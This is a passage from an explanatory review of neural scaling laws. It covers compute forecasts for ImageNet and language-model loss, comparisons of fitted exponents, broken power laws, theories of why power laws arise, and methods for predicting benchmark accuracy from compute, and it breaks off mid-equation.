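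G/14 came out a year after the 2020 forecast and had an error of 9.55%, so it can be used to check the forecast. Starting from an error of 11.5% at 10²³ FLOP, a 14th-power law requires 13 times as much compute to reach 9.55%, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining G/14 took about 5.9 × 10²² operations. At a typical utilisation of 30% to 50%, this corresponds to between 1.2 and 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP of chip capacity, the measure used in the forecast. The forecast was therefore about 7 to 11 times too high. Its starting point is rounded to a power of ten, which could account for a factor of three but not for the whole gap. G/14 needed less compute than forecast because it used a newer architecture and far more labelled images. Thompson and colleagues had written that progress would depend on finding more efficient methods.

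Nobody has reached the 5% error target, and CoCa's 91.0% accuracy was still the record in January 2026. Thompson and colleagues had not expected anyone to reach it, because they thought the cost would be prohibitive. That prediction looks right, but mostly because so many of the original labels are wrong. When Vasudevan and colleagues accepted any valid label in 2022, they found an error of 1.4%, already close to another target that Thompson and colleagues forecast would cost 10¹⁶ dollars to reach.

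Training with 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $160 million to $370 million, assuming $2 an hour for an H800 chip and 15% to 35% utilisation. This is well below the $1 billion in the 2022 forecast. GPT-6 Astra took about nine times that much compute. Developers have been willing to pay for runs of this size to train general-purpose models, but not to gain a few more points on ImageNet.

### The picture in 2026

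The exponents in this section all date from 2022 or earlier, and newer results mostly extend the range of models without adding comparable exponents. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a vision transformer more than five times as large as any earlier one that was not a mixture-of-experts model. They presented it as evidence that vision models could scale as language models had. *Compute Allocation in Bilinear Contrastive Representation Learning via Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how to divide compute in contrastive learning, the approach behind CLIP, for a simple class of models.

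Zero-shot classification has improved most clearly. The best LAION model in 2022 scored 78.0%, and its creators predicted 81.9% for a larger network trained on twice as many examples. In Volkov and colleagues' 2026 tests, which were slightly more lenient, SigLIP 2 scored 86.7% on the original labels. Going from 78.0% to 86.7% just by adding compute would take about 100 times as much compute on the LAION slope and about 23 times as much on the OpenAI slope.

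Changing the training data can raise accuracy as much as adding compute. By 2022, three Google models had already scored between 85% and 86% on ImageNet zero-shot, meaning without training on ImageNet's own labels. According to Cherti and colleagues, these models had learned from Google's private labelled images, whose categories include a match for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A zero-shot score of 86% is therefore weak evidence of how much compute went into a model unless the training data is also known.

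## What experiments on language-model loss found

Hestness and colleagues also trained language models on increasingly large portions of a billion-word dataset and found that loss per word followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.066. For models that predicted text one character at a time, the exponent was about 0.095. In either case, halving the loss would take more than a thousand times as much data.

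### The power laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked mainly with transformers, the attention-based networks behind almost all later language models, and varied model size and compute as well as data. They trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary tables, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When only one resource was in short supply, loss followed a pure power law in that resource.

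| Resource in short supply | Exponent | Range of the trend | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.050 | Eight orders of magnitude | 11% |
| Parameters | 0.076 | Six | 16% |
| Data | 0.095 | Two | 20% |

Compute has the smallest exponent because extra compute has to be split between a larger model and more training. The compute figures behind that exponent are estimates, not counts of the operations used. Large batches finish a run sooner but use more operations, so Kaplan and colleagues estimated the least compute that would have been needed to reach each loss with very small batches.

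The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A transformer with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. However, with an exponent of 0.05, closing even a 3% gap in loss takes about 1.8 times as much compute.

The three power laws cannot all hold forever. A model's loss can't go below what the parameter law allows for its size, or below what the data law allows for its dataset. If model size grows with compute C as C^a and data as C^(1−a), these limits fall as C^(−0.076a) and C^(−0.095(1−a)). The best choice is a = 0.56, which lets the loss fall as C^(−0.042), more slowly than the C^(−0.050) of the compute law. The compute line would therefore have to bend eventually, even if text were perfectly predictable. Later in 2020, Henighan and colleagues examined the conflict between the data and compute trends.

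### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper (2020) extended the compute curve. Henighan and colleagues reproduce its fit, which has an exponent of 0.048 and still no floor. Training GPT-3 took about 250 times as much compute as a standard-length run of Kaplan and colleagues' largest model would have. At GPT-3's budget, Kaplan and colleagues' curve gives a loss of 1.77 and the GPT-3 curve gives 1.74. The two agree closely even though they come from models trained on different text.

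Henighan and colleagues then found that the same equation, a power law with a floor, fitted the loss on images, video and mathematics problems, each with its own floor and exponent. They interpreted the reducible loss, the part above the floor, as the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. They could not estimate a floor for language because the loss curve had flattened too little, even for the largest models of the time.

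OpenAI included a floor in its accurate 2023 forecast of GPT-4's loss. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute implies that the largest run behind the forecast used no more than about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer could therefore forecast a frontier model's loss before paying to train it, although outsiders could not repeat the test because it used private code.

### The Delphi ladder and other open experiments

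Outsiders can now run such tests on Delphi, a family of open language models from the Marin project, all trained with the same recipe on web text, code and mathematics. Mlodozeniec and Frei describe 88 runs. Of these, 81 form an isoFLOP sweep over seven budgets from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, including some models whose size and token count are deliberately unbalanced. One has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The other seven runs test the forecasts, with three at 10²¹ FLOP, three at 10²² and one at 10²³. The largest run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens.

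The team registered its forecast for the largest run in advance, so it couldn't choose a curve after seeing the result. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less compute than the run, according to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the models.

*Meta Models* (2026) compares several ways of predicting all seven test runs:

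| Method | Average error (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| Delphi team's forecast | 0.018 |
| Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs | 0.149 |
| Chinchilla formula, corrected by a machine-learning model | 0.009 |

An error of 0.149 is larger than the reduction in loss from going from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP on the corrected Chinchilla curve, which is about 0.11. The same small runs can produce a very good forecast or a nearly useless one. The machine-learning correction has the lowest average error, but its error rises from 0.006 at 10²² FLOP to 0.032 at 10²³, and unlike the Delphi team's forecast, it was made after the runs had finished. The team may also have been somewhat lucky on the largest run. Its 0.2% error there is about 0.005 if the loss was between 2 and 3 nats, well below its average error.

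In *Universal scaling law*, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026) predicted the loss throughout training as well as at the end. They kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed and plotted each run's loss against the fraction of training completed. After rescaling, runs of different sizes followed nearly the same curve. They fitted this curve to models with 1.18 to 4.16 billion parameters, then predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 0.5% at every point in training. This was a much shorter extrapolation than Delphi's.

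The loss halfway through training therefore has the same compute exponent as the final loss, but a different height and floor. Half-finished runs can be used in a scaling curve if they are all at the same stage, but mixing them with finished runs would distort the curve.

### Why 0.05 and 0.15 can both be right

| Study | What varied | Floor fitted? | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Data, word models | No | 0.066 |
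| Hestness and colleagues | Data, character models | No | 0.094 to 0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Data | No | 0.095 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Parameters | No | 0.076 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Compute | No | 0.050 |
| GPT-3 paper | Compute | No | 0.048 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Compute, video | Yes (0.95) | 0.14 |
| Henighan and colleagues | Compute, mathematics problems | Yes (0.14) | 0.17 |
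| Hoffmann and colleagues | Compute, derived from parameters and data | Yes (1.69) | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Same runs, refitted | Yes (1.82) | 0.178 |
| Bu and colleagues | Compute, fixed tokens per parameter | Yes | 0.091 |

For text, the compute exponent is about 0.05 when the curve fitted to the loss has no floor. With a floor, the exponent ranges from 0.09 to 0.18, because it then applies only to the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor.

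Of the three curves, the one with the largest exponent predicts the smallest fall in loss, and the other two predict nearly equal falls, because each exponent applies to a different amount of loss. At 10²¹ FLOP, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 applies to a loss of 2.35 nats, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by 0.26. The corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178 applies to a reducible loss of only 0.49, so the fall is 0.16. Bu and colleagues' formula, with an exponent of 0.091 and a reducible loss of 1.43, gives a fall of 0.27. The remaining differences could come from the training text, the tokenizers and better methods, since these are losses per token on different data.

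Whether the curve includes a floor does matter for extrapolation. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to the five smallest models in the open Pythia family and used them to predict the larger ones. Without a floor, the predicted loss of the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. Including a floor reduced the average error on the LAMBADA test from 22% to 6% for models trained on the standard text, and from 22% to 10% for models trained on text with duplicates removed. The largest model had only about nine times as many parameters as the largest one in the fit, so a curve without a floor can become inaccurate even over a short extrapolation, although the 2020 curve predicted loss well up to GPT-3.

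### What changes the slope and what shifts the curve

If a new method reaches any given loss with half the compute, the whole curve moves to the left on log-log axes and keeps its slope. If the percentage saved grows with scale, the slope becomes steeper. Forecasters care about the difference because a shift is a one-off gain, while the gain from even a slightly steeper slope compounds as compute increases.

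**Architecture** mostly shifts the curve and barely changes its exponent. Hestness and colleagues compared LSTMs, an older kind of network, at two depths with a network of a different structure, and all three models had nearly the same exponent. Doubling the LSTM's depth made accuracy about 1.5% worse at every amount of data.

Sahoo and colleagues made a more drastic comparison. They trained ordinary autoregressive models, which write one token after another, and three kinds of diffusion model, which refine a whole passage at once. Loss fell with compute at a similar rate in all of them, but the diffusion models needed far more compute to match the autoregressive models:

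| Type of diffusion model | Compute needed for equal loss |
|---|---|
| Masked, original training objective | 16 times |
| Masked, less noisy training objective | 14 times |
| Uniform-state | 23 times |
| Hybrid of masked and autoregressive | 32 times |

With an exponent of 0.05, a model that needs 14 times as much compute to match another's loss has a loss about 14% higher at the same budget. The true gaps may be smaller, because the diffusion models' reported losses are upper bounds. The budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of 17, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest difference in slope.

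**The optimizer**, the rule for updating the parameters, can lower the loss curve or change its exponent. When Hestness and colleagues switched their character models from plain gradient descent to the Adam optimizer, loss fell by about 5% and the exponent barely changed. Training on about 1.7 times as much data would have lowered the loss by the same amount.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* reports changes in the slope of loss against compute. It introduces ADANA, an optimizer that averages over a longer stretch of past updates as training goes on, and compares it with AdamW, the usual choice, on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with scale. With a different value for one of ADANA's settings, its advantage over AdamW shrank with scale, as did that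 of Muon, another recent optimizer.

These changes in slope are tiny. If the ratio had risen from 1 to 1.4 over the experiment's 19,000-fold range of compute, the exponent would have changed only from 0.050 to 0.052. But over a further 100,000-fold increase, the ratio would reach 2.1, so an optimizer chosen from small experiments can be the wrong one for a large run.

**The split between parameters and data** changes the slope much more. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing data only as C^0.27. If the corrected Chinchilla formula is right, the loss from limited data then falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.366), or about C^(−0.10). This eventually makes up most of the reducible loss, so a developer who followed the advice would end up with an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.18. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes the same comparison with the Chinchilla formula and finds that,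 above about 10²³ FLOP, the compute saved by switching to the better split grows roughly as a power of the budget.

Data probably affects the slope too, but the evidence for text is weaker than for images. Henighan and colleagues used nearly the same architecture for every kind of data and found widely varying exponents. But their equation for language, unlike those for other kinds of data, has no floor, so part of the variation comes from the choice of equation. Hestness and colleagues had hoped that filtering the training data might steepen the curve, since nothing else they tried did.

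The loss also depends on the test text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount at every model size. Averaging over many kinds of text can hide such gaps, so Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tracked them across 255 models trained with budgets of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. The gaps did not all change in the same way as compute grew.

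### When new text runs out

All these curves apply only if the developer can find enough new text. The corrected Chinchilla formula can be used to estimate roughly how much higher the loss would be if the text ran out. For example, a developer might train a model with 5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which uses 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and then get 100 times as much compute.

| How the developer uses the extra compute | Predicted loss |
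|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.22 |
| Larger model, same 100 billion tokens read once | 2.06 |
| Larger model, same tokens read four times, if repeats were as good as new text | 2.00 |
| Larger model and ten times as much new text | 1.99 |

With only one pass through the 100 billion tokens, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 2.01, although the formula gives a minimum of 1.82 with unlimited text. On a graph, this limit would look like irreducible loss, so a forecaster could mistake a shortage of text for a limit on how predictable text is.

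Training on the text four times closes most of the gap if repeated tokens are as useful as new ones. That assumption seems reasonable for four passes but can't hold for hundreds, because a model eventually memorises its training text.

Increasing model size on its own has the same problem. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting. In the second row of the table, the model is 100 times as large but has no new data, so the predicted loss is almost certainly lower than ordinary training methods would achieve.

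Better methods can prevent some of the damage. In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues studied training with a fixed amount of text and no limit on compute. With existing recipes, adding passes and parameters led to overfitting. They then tuned weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, and found that the best setting was 30 times the usual one. With this setting, loss fell steadily as models grew, following a power law in the number of parameters. The level that curve approaches gave them an estimate of the lowest loss the recipe could reach on that text.

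## Testing whether the gains follow a smooth power law

Anyone who forecasts from a power law assumes that the fitted curve continues past the largest training run. A good fit is weak evidence that it does, because very different curves can look alike over the range of compute tested.

### Three curves that agree and then separate

Three invented curves give loss L as a function of compute C, measured relative to the smallest run. The first is a power law with a floor, L = 2 + 0.8C^(−0.10). The second is logarithmic, L = 2.79 − 0.147 log₁₀ C. The third is a power law with no floor, whose exponent rises from 0.024 to 0.074 at about C = 1,000.

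| Relative compute | Power law with a floor | Logarithmic curve | Bent curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.800 | 2.790 | 2.790 |
| 10 | 2.635 | 2.643 | 2.640 |
| 100 | 2.505 | 2.496 | 2.498 |
| 1,000 | 2.401 | 2.349 | 2.356 |
| 10,000 | 2.318 | 2.202 | 1.993 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.201 | 1.908 | 1.418 |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, the curves never differ by more than 0.01. At a million times the starting compute, they range from 1.42 to 2.20.

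Suppose the curve with the floor is the true one, and an analyst has five runs from it, with compute evenly spaced on a log scale from 1 to 100. A straight line fitted to them on log-log axes has an R² of 0.997 and an exponent of 0.024, although the true curve isn't straight and its exponent is 0.10. R² is high because the loss falls steadily, and a line captures most of any steady fall. The loss also changes by only 11% in total, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over such a small change.

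### Residual patterns

The simplest test is to plot the residuals, the distances of the runs from the fitted line, against compute. If the line is right, the residuals should scatter randomly. In the example, the runs at both ends lie about 0.24% above the line and the three in the middle lie 0.12% to 0.24% below it, as expected if the curve is flattening. If it were steepening, the ends would lie below the line and the middle above it.

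Noise can hide deviations this small. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 0.1%, one run at each of the five compute levels is enough to detect the bend, but with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the analyst needs about five runs at each level to get a result two standard errors from zero. Widening the range of compute usually helps more than repeating runs, because the bend grows with the range.

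### Comparing rival forms

Residuals can show that a line is wrong but not what should replace it. The next test is to fit several equations to the same runs and compare their errors. An equation with more constants nearly always fits better, so the comparison has to include a penalty. A common choice for small samples is the corrected Akaike information criterion:

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

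Here n is the number of runs, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of estimated constants, including the size of the noise. The preferred equation is the one with the lowest value. A power law with a floor has k = 4, and one with a floor and a bend has k = 7. With 12 runs, the bent version is preferred only if its RSS is less than about a tenth of the other's. With 100 runs, an RSS 7% smaller is enough.

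*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) used this criterion to choose among four scaling equations for neural networks in that field. It selected a bent power law for the effect of dataset size and a power law with a floor for that of model size. The best equation can therefore differ between resources, even for the same models.

The strength of the evidence also depends on which curves the power law is compared with. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compared power laws with exponential curves, each with a floor, for small transformers trained on text and on simpler sequences. The power laws' squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller for dataset size and, with one exception, 5 to 100 times smaller for model size. These results convincingly rule out exponential decay, but exponentials are easy to outperform over several orders of magnitude, and a logarithmic or bent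 curve would have been a harder test.

### Predicting larger runs

The most demanding test is to compare how well the rival forms predict the results of held-out larger runs. In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued that researchers should judge scaling laws this way instead of reporting the best-fitting constants.

Their main example is a vision transformer pretrained on JFT-300M and scored on ImageNet with ten labelled images per class. They fitted power laws with a floor to its error after up to 500 million training examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 were almost indistinguishable over that range because a change in the exponent could be offset by a change in the floor, as in the Chinchilla fits. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 gave the best predictions for 1 to 2 billion examples. Halving the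 error above the floor takes 18 times as many examples with an exponent of 0.24 and under 6 times as many with 0.40. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to the number of examples processed, so using the wrong one of these exponents would put a forecast of the compute needed off by a factor of about three.

They also proposed a new equation:

(y − y_∞) / (y₀ − y)^α = βx^(−c)

Here y is the error or loss, x is the amount of data, y_∞ is the floor and y₀ is the score from random guessing. A weak model starts near y₀, improves through a transition and eventually follows a power law with a floor. With α = 0, the equation is a power law with a floor at every scale.

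They tested the new equation on 92 learning curves: 72 for image classification, five for machine translation, five for language modelling and ten for language tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. In each domain they fitted the competing equations to results from smaller amounts of data and used them to predict the rest. The new equation gave the best predictions on more than 70% of the image tasks. On translation, a pure power law's predictions of the held-out loss were off by roughly 20%, compared with 1% to 3% for the new equation. For language-model loss, an ordinary power law with a floor did almost as well as the new equation.

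The test's weakness is that the held-out points extend to only twice the largest compute used in the fit. At that point, the three curves in the invented example are still within 0.02 of one another, but at 300 times the largest fitted compute, each differs from the others by at least 6%. The preregistered Delphi forecast for language models came within 0.2% of the final loss of a run 300 times as large, so it is much stronger evidence that loss follows a smooth curve, at least for that recipe and range.

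### Broken neural scaling laws

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, took an equation that astrophysicists use and applied it to neural networks. It joins several power laws smoothly:

y = a + bx^(−c₀) × Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

The symbol Π multiplies together the brackets for i = 1 to n, one for each bend, or "break", in the curve. The constant a is the floor, b sets the height and c₀ is the first exponent. Break i happens at x = dᵢ and adds cᵢ to the exponent, while fᵢ sets how gradual the change is. When x is much smaller than dᵢ, the bracket is close to 1 and has almost no effect. When x is much larger, the bracket is close to (x/dᵢ)^(−cᵢ), which is another power law. The bent curve in the table above is an example, with a = 0, b = 2.79, c₀ = 0.024, c₁ = 0.05, d₁ = 1,000 and f₁ = 0.1.

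If cᵢ is negative, the curve can flatten or turn upwards. This lets the equation describe double descent, in which performance gets worse for a while as a model or dataset grows and then improves again. The equation can also describe sudden jumps in benchmark scores.

Caballero and colleagues tested the equation on the tasks that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had collected, mostly with the amount of training data on the horizontal axis. The image tasks measure few-shot error on ImageNet and three smaller datasets for convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, all pretrained on JFT-300M. The language tasks are translation, language modelling and BIG-Bench.

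| Form | Best on image tasks (of 72) | Best on language tasks (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 3% | 10% |
| Power law with a floor | 4% | 5% |
| Power law that levels off at small scale | 10% | 10% |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' equation | 14% | 0% |
| Broken power law | 69% | 75% |

A win counts towards these percentages however small it is. The gains were large for the vision transformer in Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' example, where the typical error in predicting ten-shot ImageNet error was 4.6% for a power law with a floor, 1.4% for their equation and 0.6% for the broken power law. On language-model loss, the ordinary power law with a floor was accurate to within 0.2%, and the broken power law was best on only three of five models. On a few image tasks, the broken power law did worse than a plain power law.

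The evidence is thinner for compute itself. Caballero and colleagues fitted a broken power law to the vision transformer compute curves that Zhai and colleagues had described with a double-saturating power law. Its prediction error on ten-shot error was 0.9%, compared with 1.5% for the earlier form, with an uncertainty of 0.5 to 0.7 points on each. For models fine-tuned on ImageNet, the two forms had nearly the same prediction error.

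### Extra constants and unseen bends

The equation has six constants with one break, and Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. Its good fit could therefore be due only to its flexibility. They respond that they scored it on points it had not been fitted to, where needless flexibility usually makes predictions worse. They also suggest choosing the number of breaks by setting aside the largest of the fitted points and keeping the number that best predicts them.

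A later paper, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), supports the reply. It extended the equation to several resources at once, such as model size, data and training steps, and compared it with three simplified versions that can approximate the same curves if given enough breaks. The full version gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, so flexibility alone doesn't explain its success. On Hoffmann and colleagues' original data, its error in predicting held-out loss was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the standard Chinchilla formula. However, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues ran the comparison on their own equation and designed the three simplified versions themselves.

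*Practical Scaling Laws* found the 2022 equation less accurate than the Chinchilla formula on held-out high-compute runs from each of five published sets of language models. On the Chinchilla runs, the errors were 6.7% for the 2022 equation and 2.3% for the Chinchilla formula. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the runs vary model size and data separately and the 2022 equation accepts only one variable. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' equation has the same limitation and was about as inaccurate, so the breaks in the 2022 equation probably did not cause its larger errors.

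Caballero and colleagues largely concede the objection that a broken power law can't predict a bend beyond the data. They trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. To predict performance on larger datasets, they needed runs with at least 720 examples. Even when they simulated the fitted curve without noise, as if averaging over unlimited runs, they still needed data from at least 415 examples.

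On the invented bent curve, at C = 100, a tenth of the way to the break, the coming bend changes the loss by about one part in two trillion, which no experiment could detect. If the break were ten times as gradual (f₁ = 1), the loss there would change by 0.5%, which careful measurement might detect. A broken power law can therefore extrapolate past a bend that has already begun to show, but neither it nor any other method that relies only on the curve can predict a sharp bend from well before it.

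Some researchers have responded by moving away from a single fitted formula. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that extrapolating from one best curve is inherently uncertain and proposes a Bayesian method instead. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how other models will scale, because their behaviour varies so much. Both approaches still leave a need for evidence about what happens at larger scales.

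### Why loss might follow a power law

A theory of why power laws arise could provide some of that evidence by showing when to expect one and what determines its exponent. Three kinds of explanation have received the most attention.

**Structure of the data.** Suppose the examples lie on a surface with d dimensions, where d is far smaller than the number of pixels or words in each example. With D examples, the distance between neighbouring ones is proportional to D^(−1/d). If a model's error on a new example grows with the distance to the nearest training example, error falls roughly as D^(−1/d). With ten dimensions, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data.

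Alabdulmohsin and colleagues note that this account fits the observations that exponents are usually much smaller than 1 and seem not to depend on network size once the network is large enough. But the account is hard to test because nobody knows d for text. If the exponent is exactly 1/d, Kaplan and colleagues' data exponent implies about 11 dimensions and the corrected Chinchilla exponent implies about 3.

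A related argument concerns the order in which a network learns patterns. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) illustrate it with polynomials in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*. When many polynomials fit the data perfectly, gradient descent finds the one with the smallest coefficients, which in the usual units is the one that fits as much as possible with simple terms. Each pattern has an eigenvalue that measures how easy it is to learn. If the eigenvalues fall as a power α of their rank, the theory predicts a loss exponent of α − 1.

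*On the origin of neural scaling laws* challenges the idea that power laws in the loss require power laws in the data. In its experiments, two-layer transformers learned to predict random walks on a randomly connected network of about 8,000 points, which contains no power laws. The loss still followed a power law with a floor, with an exponent of about 1.0 for model size and 0.75 for data. This isn't entirely surprising, since counting how often one point follows another would give a data exponent of 1. The structure of the data still seems to influence the exponent. For transformers trained on progressively simpler imitations of English, the exponent for model size changed steadily, although the one for data stayed near 0.5.

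*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes that prediction depends on many separate skills or facts, called quanta, which a model either has or lacks. It assumes that the model learns the most frequently used quanta first, and that the k-th is useful with frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). After the model has learned n quanta, the remaining loss is the sum of the frequencies of those it hasn't learned, which is proportional to n^(−α).

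If every skill takes the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the exponent for model size is α. If a model must see a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1). Putting both exponents into the earlier formula for γ gives a compute exponent of α/(α+2).

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 puzzles and chose the puzzles' frequencies to match the theory. Networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly. On real text, however, the loss for most tokens improved at several model sizes, which suggests that each prediction draws on several skills. The loss of the open Pythia models followed a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, but only after Michaud and colleagues left out the largest of the seven, which was off the trend.

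*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. It also describes an alternative, the Domino model, in which the two exponents are equal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the original theory to limited text. In the extended theory, model size and the amount of unique data jointly limit how many skills a model can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of text.

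*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) relates loss to a network's width m, the length of its token vectors. A language model has to represent far more than m words and concepts, so their vectors overlap and interfere, which is called superposition. When many vectors share m dimensions, their squared overlaps average about 1/m, so the loss from interference falls as 1/m.

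Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in a small model that compresses and reconstructs artificial data. With little superposition, the model ignored rare features, and loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did. With a lot of superposition, the exponent for width stayed close to 1 across a wide range of feature frequencies. They also estimated a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for four families of open language models. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52, so a width exponent of 1 would mean an exponent of about 0.40 for parameters.

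The corrected Chinchilla fit allows a rough comparison. The two skill-based models take their parameter exponent from this fit, so only the values in their other columns can test them.

| | Parameters | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected Chinchilla fit | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Discrete skills (quanta) | 0.35 (assumed) | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Domino model | 0.35 (assumed) | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Superposition | 0.40 | No prediction | No prediction |

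The fitted exponents for parameters and data have standard errors of about 0.02, so the original skill theory misses the data exponent by a wide margin. The Domino model comes close, but *Physics of Skill Learning* doesn't present it as a full description of scaling. The Domino model also predicts no improvement from larger models if the frequency of skills is inversely proportional to their rank. Superposition predicts the parameter exponent fairly closely, but matching one exponent doesn't establish the cause. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the measurements on real language models concern only the output layer and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A better test would change the width or the features' frequencies and check whether interference predicts the change in loss.

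The theories also differ on what could change the slope. If the exponent comes from the data, training on a different kind of data could make the curve steeper or flatter. Under strong superposition, the frequencies of words and concepts should matter little, but how developers enlarge their models could matter a lot. Liu and colleagues observe that open models above about 70 billion parameters have grown mainly by adding layers rather than width. They expect the loss from limited depth to become more important at that scale, but their theory doesn't predict how quickly that loss falls.

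## Predicting text benchmark scores from compute

Researchers who can accurately forecast a model's loss still don't know how it will score on exam questions or coding problems. To predict scores from compute, they either predict the loss and convert it into accuracy, or fit a single curve to accuracy and compute. The errors range from under one percentage point to more than ten, depending on the benchmark.

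### From compute to loss to accuracy

Meta forecast the benchmark scores of its largest Llama 3 model in two steps, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers first used small test runs to fit a line relating training compute to the model's loss on the correct answers alone. They then fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating that loss to accuracy. For the sigmoid, they also used the older Llama 2 models, which had more training compute than the test runs. The published example is ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

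Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured task loss, the loss on the correct answer in bits per byte, and predicted it with Hoffmann and colleagues' formula in parameters N and tokens D. For MMLU, their two fitted equations are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

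accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

For a model with 13.2 billion parameters and 5 trillion training tokens, the first equation gives a loss of 0.719, and the second converts this to an accuracy of 54%. If parameters and data both grow 3.2-fold, which takes ten times as much compute, the loss falls to 0.655 and accuracy rises to 60%. (The real model scored about 51.5%. The team's own prediction was within 0.3 points of that, so the gap probably comes from rounding in the published constants.)

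The team fitted the equations to a ladder of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four training lengths each. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two models whose scores it had to predict. The errors, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
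| PIQA | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

On the two ARC benchmarks, the first equation overestimated the loss by 7% to 16%, which led the sigmoid to underestimate accuracy by a large margin. Where the sigmoid is steepest, an error of 0.01 in the loss moves predicted accuracy by 0.9 points on MMLU and 2.3 points on HellaSwag. The sigmoid also tended to be less accurate for the large model on benchmarks where a small model's loss varied more between its last ten checkpoints (correlation 0.82). Developers can check for this variation with little compute before they rely on a forecast.

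When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute, the relative error of the MMLU prediction rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder improved the predictions more than training the small ones for longer.

The choice of loss is less clear. Replacing task loss with ordinary loss on web text reduced the average error from about 4 points to between 2 and 3, mostly by improving the ARC predictions. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer task loss, because it gave better predictions for MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions, and because web text may have little in common with a new benchmark.

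### From compute straight to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, left out the loss. Their equation is

−ln Q = A/C^α

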